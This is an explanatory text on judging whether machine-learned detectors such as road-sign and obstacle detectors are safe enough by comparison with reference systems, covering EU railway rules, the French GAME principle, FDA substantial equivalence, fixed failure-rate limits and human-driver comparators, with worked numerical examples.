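Suppose a tester runs the developer's road-sign detector and an older, certified one on the same signs, and the developer's comes out slightly ahead. The developer then argues:

1. The authority has accepted the older detector as safe enough.
2. The new detector does the same job in the same conditions.
3. It performs at least as well.
4. It is therefore safe enough.

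Each premise of this argument needs checking, although the argument is attractive because it avoids having to define how safe is safe enough. The authority may have accepted the older detector only for cars with a driver ready to brake. "The same conditions" has to cover the vehicle as well as the roads, since a detector that detects signs early enough for a car may detect them too late for a heavy lorry. "At least as well" usually refers to an average, which can hide a dangerous weakness. In the American eye-screening trial, for example, one program missed a quarter of the patients with the most advanced disease.

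Regulators in several fields still accept arguments of this form. Their rules differ most in what they demand of the older system.

### Reference systems on European railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) governs how companies assess the risks of significant changes to a railway. For each hazard, the company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one.

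The older system in a comparison is called the reference system, and it must meet four conditions:

- Its record in use shows that it is acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

If it meets them, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable, and the company does not have to estimate them. It can take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or accident record. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

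The first condition prevents a company from citing a system that an authority accepted decades ago but would reject today. It also rules out a rival's detector that is on sale but has no service record.

### The French rule for metros, trams and automated vehicles

France applies a similar principle to whole transport systems. Under *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), a new metro or tram system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, for passengers, staff and everyone else. The comparison must account for experience with the existing systems and changes in good engineering practice. *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) has a similar rule for local passenger railways, and applicants for a new authorisation must show equivalence using the EU's risk-assessment principles.

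The French technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, STRMTG, explains how to apply the rule in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsatisfactory system can't justify opening a new one. The company must also identify where the reference system falls short of current standards, and either correct each shortfall or justify it.

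Two years without an accident is too short to show that accidents are rare enough. If 50 trains run 16 hours a day for two years without an accident, they accumulate 584,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about five per million hours. That bound is about 50 times the limit in the Bremen study of driverless freight trains. Counting near misses helps because they are more common than accidents and reveal problems sooner.

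Because the comparison is "overall", a company may offset a weakness in the design with another design feature or an operating rule, such as a lower speed. But STRMTG won't let fewer accidents to individuals, such as trams hitting pedestrians, make up for a higher risk of derailments or collisions.

STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) extends the method to automated road transport, including driverless goods vehicles. The reference should normally be another automated road system. The company must find every difference between the two systems and show, for each one, that safety has not fallen. It must also analyse each route separately, because STRMTG considers every route unique. If no comparable system exists, the company can do a dedicated safety study instead.

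Listing the differences is harder for a learned function than for most equipment. If a new brake has the same valves as an old one, engineers can expect many of the same faults. Two detectors can have the same camera, network design and success rate and still miss different signs, because training gave them different parameters. A reviewer can list differences in their training data and operating domains, but can't tell from the parameters which signs each will miss. The European Commission notes in a recital to the EU railway regulation that companies frequently use explicit risk estimation for complex or innovative changes, and a learned obstacle detector is usually both.

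### Substantial equivalence in American medicine

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale in the United States are compared with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Under section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

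This route can start from well-tested products. IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, had no suitable predicate, so the FDA assessed it in 2018 under a separate procedure for new types of device, using evidence from the trial of 900 patients. The FDA then accepted IDx-DR as the predicate for EyeArt, which it cleared in 2020.

However, the Act also allows predicates that were on the market before 28 May 1976, when the modern device law took effect, and nobody had to prove they were safe. A predicate doesn't need a good service record either. The Act excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated, but a faulty device that its manufacturer withdrew voluntarily can still be a predicate. In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with known design problems.

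Under FDA regulations, clearance doesn't denote official approval of a device. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) concluded that the clearance process generally doesn't evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't do so while the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. A developer that cites a clearance has therefore shown that its product resembles an earlier one, so a reviewer still needs to know what evidence supported that earlier product.

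### Fixed limits

A fixed limit sets the largest acceptable failure rate without reference to any particular product. The EU railway regulation has two, for failures of technical functions that could lead directly to an accident:

| Most credible result of the failure | Highest frequency per operating hour |
|---|---|
| An accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million hours |
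| An accident that typically affects many people and kills several | 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours |

A company that demonstrates the relevant rate does not have to reduce the risk further, as long as it also controls design faults and records the conditions for safe use.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out such a limit for a stop-sign detector without using any rival's score. The detector may overlook a sign without flagging its answer as doubtful in at most 0.2% of images that contain one. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 representative images, it must have fewer than 149 such misses. They then allow for cars that leave the operating domain, such as by crossing from Germany into France. If this affects 0.05% of images and the detector fails on all of them,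 only about 0.15% remains for ordinary misses, and the limit in the same test falls to about 105.

Someone still has to choose the 0.2%, and such choices often rest on a comparison. One method that Kläs and colleagues mention, positive risk balance, requires the new system to do less harm than whatever it replaces. Another, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so developers who follow it have to justify their own.

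### Human drivers as the comparator

For automated vehicles, the comparator is often a person. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The words "careful and competent" matter because a vehicle could match the average driver and still be much more dangerous than most drivers. For example, if a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance, the average crash rate is 1.8 times that of the other nine-tenths.

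A test meant to compare a system with humans can easily omit any measurement of human performance, as the stop-sign example shows. Hawkins writes that verification must show the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. But the haze test described earlier compares the chosen model only with its fixed target score. He gives no figure for human drivers, so the detector may be better or worse than a person.

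To support the claim about people, the team could show a group of drivers recordings of foggy approaches, run the detector on the same recordings, and measure how far away the sign is when each first detects it. This would compare only detection, though. Sensible drivers also slow down in fog, so a detector that detects signs from as far away as they do would be less safe in a car that keeps to its normal speed.

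Human and detector errors are also distributed differently. Suppose drivers miss one stop sign in 1,000 through inattention, and a detector has the same miss rate but always misses the same signs. If 5,000 cars a day approach one of those signs, about five human drivers would miss it, whereas the detector would miss it all 5,000 times. The detector is probably more dangerous at that junction, although its developer could correct the fault in the whole fleet once someone noticed it.

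### When the best detector is not safe enough

Suppose a driverless freight train meets an obstacle twice a day. The best detector on the market misses one obstacle in 1,000, and its nearest rival misses five. If the train relies on the best one alone, the rate of dangerous failures is

2/24 × 0.001 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one every 500 days. That is more than 800 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit without help, the detector could miss only about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Its lead over the rival is real, and a railway that has to buy one of them should buy it, but the lead has no bearing on whether the train may run without a driver.

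The developer could add independent channels, as the Bremen study did, or propose fences that keep most obstacles off the track. The regulation allows a less demanding limit where such barriers achieve the same level of safety.

A human driver might not meet the limit either. A driver who missed one obstacle in 1,000 would fail it by the same margin, but the regulation excludes human operators from its definition of a technical system, so the limit has never applied to them. The limit may therefore be far stricter than anything railways have required of the drivers a camera would replace. The regulation does allow a company to use a less strict limit for a specific hazard if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will be maintained. To show this, the company would need good measurements of how often drivers miss obstacles and how often a driver who sees one can still stop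 in time.

### When a below-average detector is safe enough

Now suppose that the safety analysis allows a car to miss two stop signs in 1,000. Its detector misses 10% of signs, while the industry average is 3%. But the car also has a stored map that contains 99% of stop signs, and it stops if either source reports one. If the two fail independently, the car misses

10% × 1% = 0.1% of signs,

which is half the limit. A car with an average detector and no map misses 3%, or 15 times the limit.

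This design depends on how well the detector performs on signs missing from the map. Many of these will be new signs or temporary ones at roadworks, which may also be difficult to detect. If the detector misses 30% of the unmapped signs, the car misses 0.3% of all signs and exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit, the detector can miss at most 20% of them.

The developer should therefore test the detector on signs that are missing from the map. If it misses no more than 13 of 100 such signs, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate on them is below 20%. This small test is better evidence of the car's safety than the 10% overall miss rate or any comparison with rivals. The authority would also have to check that the map contains 99% of signs and that the car doesn't stop for signs that councils have removed.

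Kläs and colleagues describe another case in which a weak detector may be acceptable. If people have always accepted a small risk without any warning system, a warning that often fails to sound may be better than none. This holds only if people don't look less carefully because they rely on the warning. Kläs and colleagues also want the developer to show that it has removed faults as far as reasonably practicable, so that it can't use a lenient limit to excuse careless work.

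### Weak industries, long chains and missing safeguards

An entire industry may be inadequate. All seven chest X-ray programs in the comparison described earlier had European approval, yet the least sensitive found only a fifth of the visible cancers. A new program could outperform that one and still miss most visible cancers. Defenders of comparison can reply that a proper reference system needs a good record in service as well as approval. This reply is fair for the railway rules but weaker for American devices, where the law doesn't require such a record.

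Standards may also slip when each product only needs to match the one before it. A well-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip whose metal surfaces rubbed together. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, without a clinical trial. The manufacturer recalled it in 2010, after registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the implant back through nearly a hundred devices and more than five decades.

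The case shows that a long chain of accepted comparisons can end in an unsafe product. Nobody measured the shortfall at each step, so the case doesn't show that small shortfalls added up. The hip implant combined features of several predecessors, and that combination may have been the problem instead.

Similar chains exist for learned functions. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without machine learning, and in radiology the task often changed along the chain. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component, so there is little evidence of harm. But the devices were new, and faults in diagnostic software can take years to be discovered.

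The railway regulation guards against slow drift. A company judging whether a change is significant must also count recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. Ten small updates to a detector could require a full risk assessment even if no single update would. Comparing each version with the original also prevents drift, but it keeps the standard where it was when the original appeared. The French rule avoids this by also requiring companies to consider current engineering practice.

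The third objection is that an accepted system may depend on safeguards that the new one lacks. The National Academies note that medical imaging software commonly advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient, whereas many safety-critical systems have to be safe without human intervention. If a program misses 10% of tumours but a radiologist catches nine-tenths of those, only 1% are missed overall. A second program that also misses 10% but works alone would match the first in a paired test, yet miss ten times as many tumours in use. Comparing each system together with the people who check its output would reveal the difference.

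### The case for accepting a better product

It may be impossible to demonstrate that a system meets a fixed limit. For the stricter railway limit, a company would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 1,000 trains running day and night for more than 340 years. Calculating the failure rate from the error rates of the system's parts avoids the wait, but the result depends heavily on assumptions. The Bremen study's train, for example, would exceed its limit if even a tiny share of obstacles were invisible to every channel. Under the regulation, minor changes in assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements, a condition that would be hard to satisfy with such a calculation.

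Comparison is much easier for common errors, since testing two detectors on the same few thousand cases can show which one misses more signs. Comparison doesn't help with very rare errors. If both the new system and its reference fail once in ten million hours, the company needs tens of millions of hours to show that the new one is no worse.

The other argument is that rejecting an imperfect system can lead to more crashes. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes a year at a group of junctions, an automated system would cause 60, and the fixed limit allows ten. If an authority waits five years for a system that meets the limit, there will be 200 serious crashes that the imperfect system would have prevented.

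STRMTG rejects one version of this argument. A company may not count the safety gained when passengers move from ordinary road vehicles to a new tram or automated shuttle. STRMTG explains in its guide for metros and trams that counting this gain would make future systems less safe. Almost any tram is safer than a car, so a tram less safe than every existing tram could pass. But refusing to count such gains can also delay a service that would save lives.

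The argument that refusing approval does harm is strongest when the new product directly replaces something worse and people use it no more than they used the old one. It is weaker if the product creates extra traffic or draws passengers away from trains. An authority could approve the system for the junctions where it replaces human drivers, set an expiry date, and require a lower crash rate for renewal. This would also fit the National Academies' view that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents.

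### Comparison as a check for errors

Comparison has a more modest use that doesn't depend on any product being safe. Published success rates give the reviewer a rough range to expect, and a result far outside it needs an explanation.

Suppose similar road-sign detectors find between 94% and 97% of signs, and a developer reports 99.9%. A result this high more often comes from test images that were also in the training data, or from a test with few difficult signs, than from a breakthrough. The developer may also have counted a sign as found after a single detection. The reviewer can start with the search for duplicates and the table of conditions, which take little effort.

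A small test on new signs can then resolve most of the doubt about the claimed success rate. On 300 new signs, a detector with a true success rate of 99.9% will miss three or more in only about one test in 280. A detector with a true rate of 96% will miss about 12 on average, and has less than one chance in 1,000 of missing fewer than three. Three or more misses are therefore a good reason to reject the claim of 99.9%, at least if the new signs are no harder than those the claim covers.

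A rate far below the published ones also needs an explanation. The test may be unusually hard, or the labels may be wrong, as in the medical benchmark where label errors lowered leading models' scores by 16 to 23 points. The developer may also have chosen a small model because the car's computer is slow, and be using a map to compensate for the model's misses. If so, the reviewer should ask for evidence about the map. A rate slightly below the published range is less suspicious, because companies with poor results are less likely to publish them.

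A rate within the normal range doesn't rule out these errors. If a detector finds 88% of signs in new images, but half of the test images were also in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 94%. The reviewer would see nothing unusual in that score, so the search for duplicates is still necessary.
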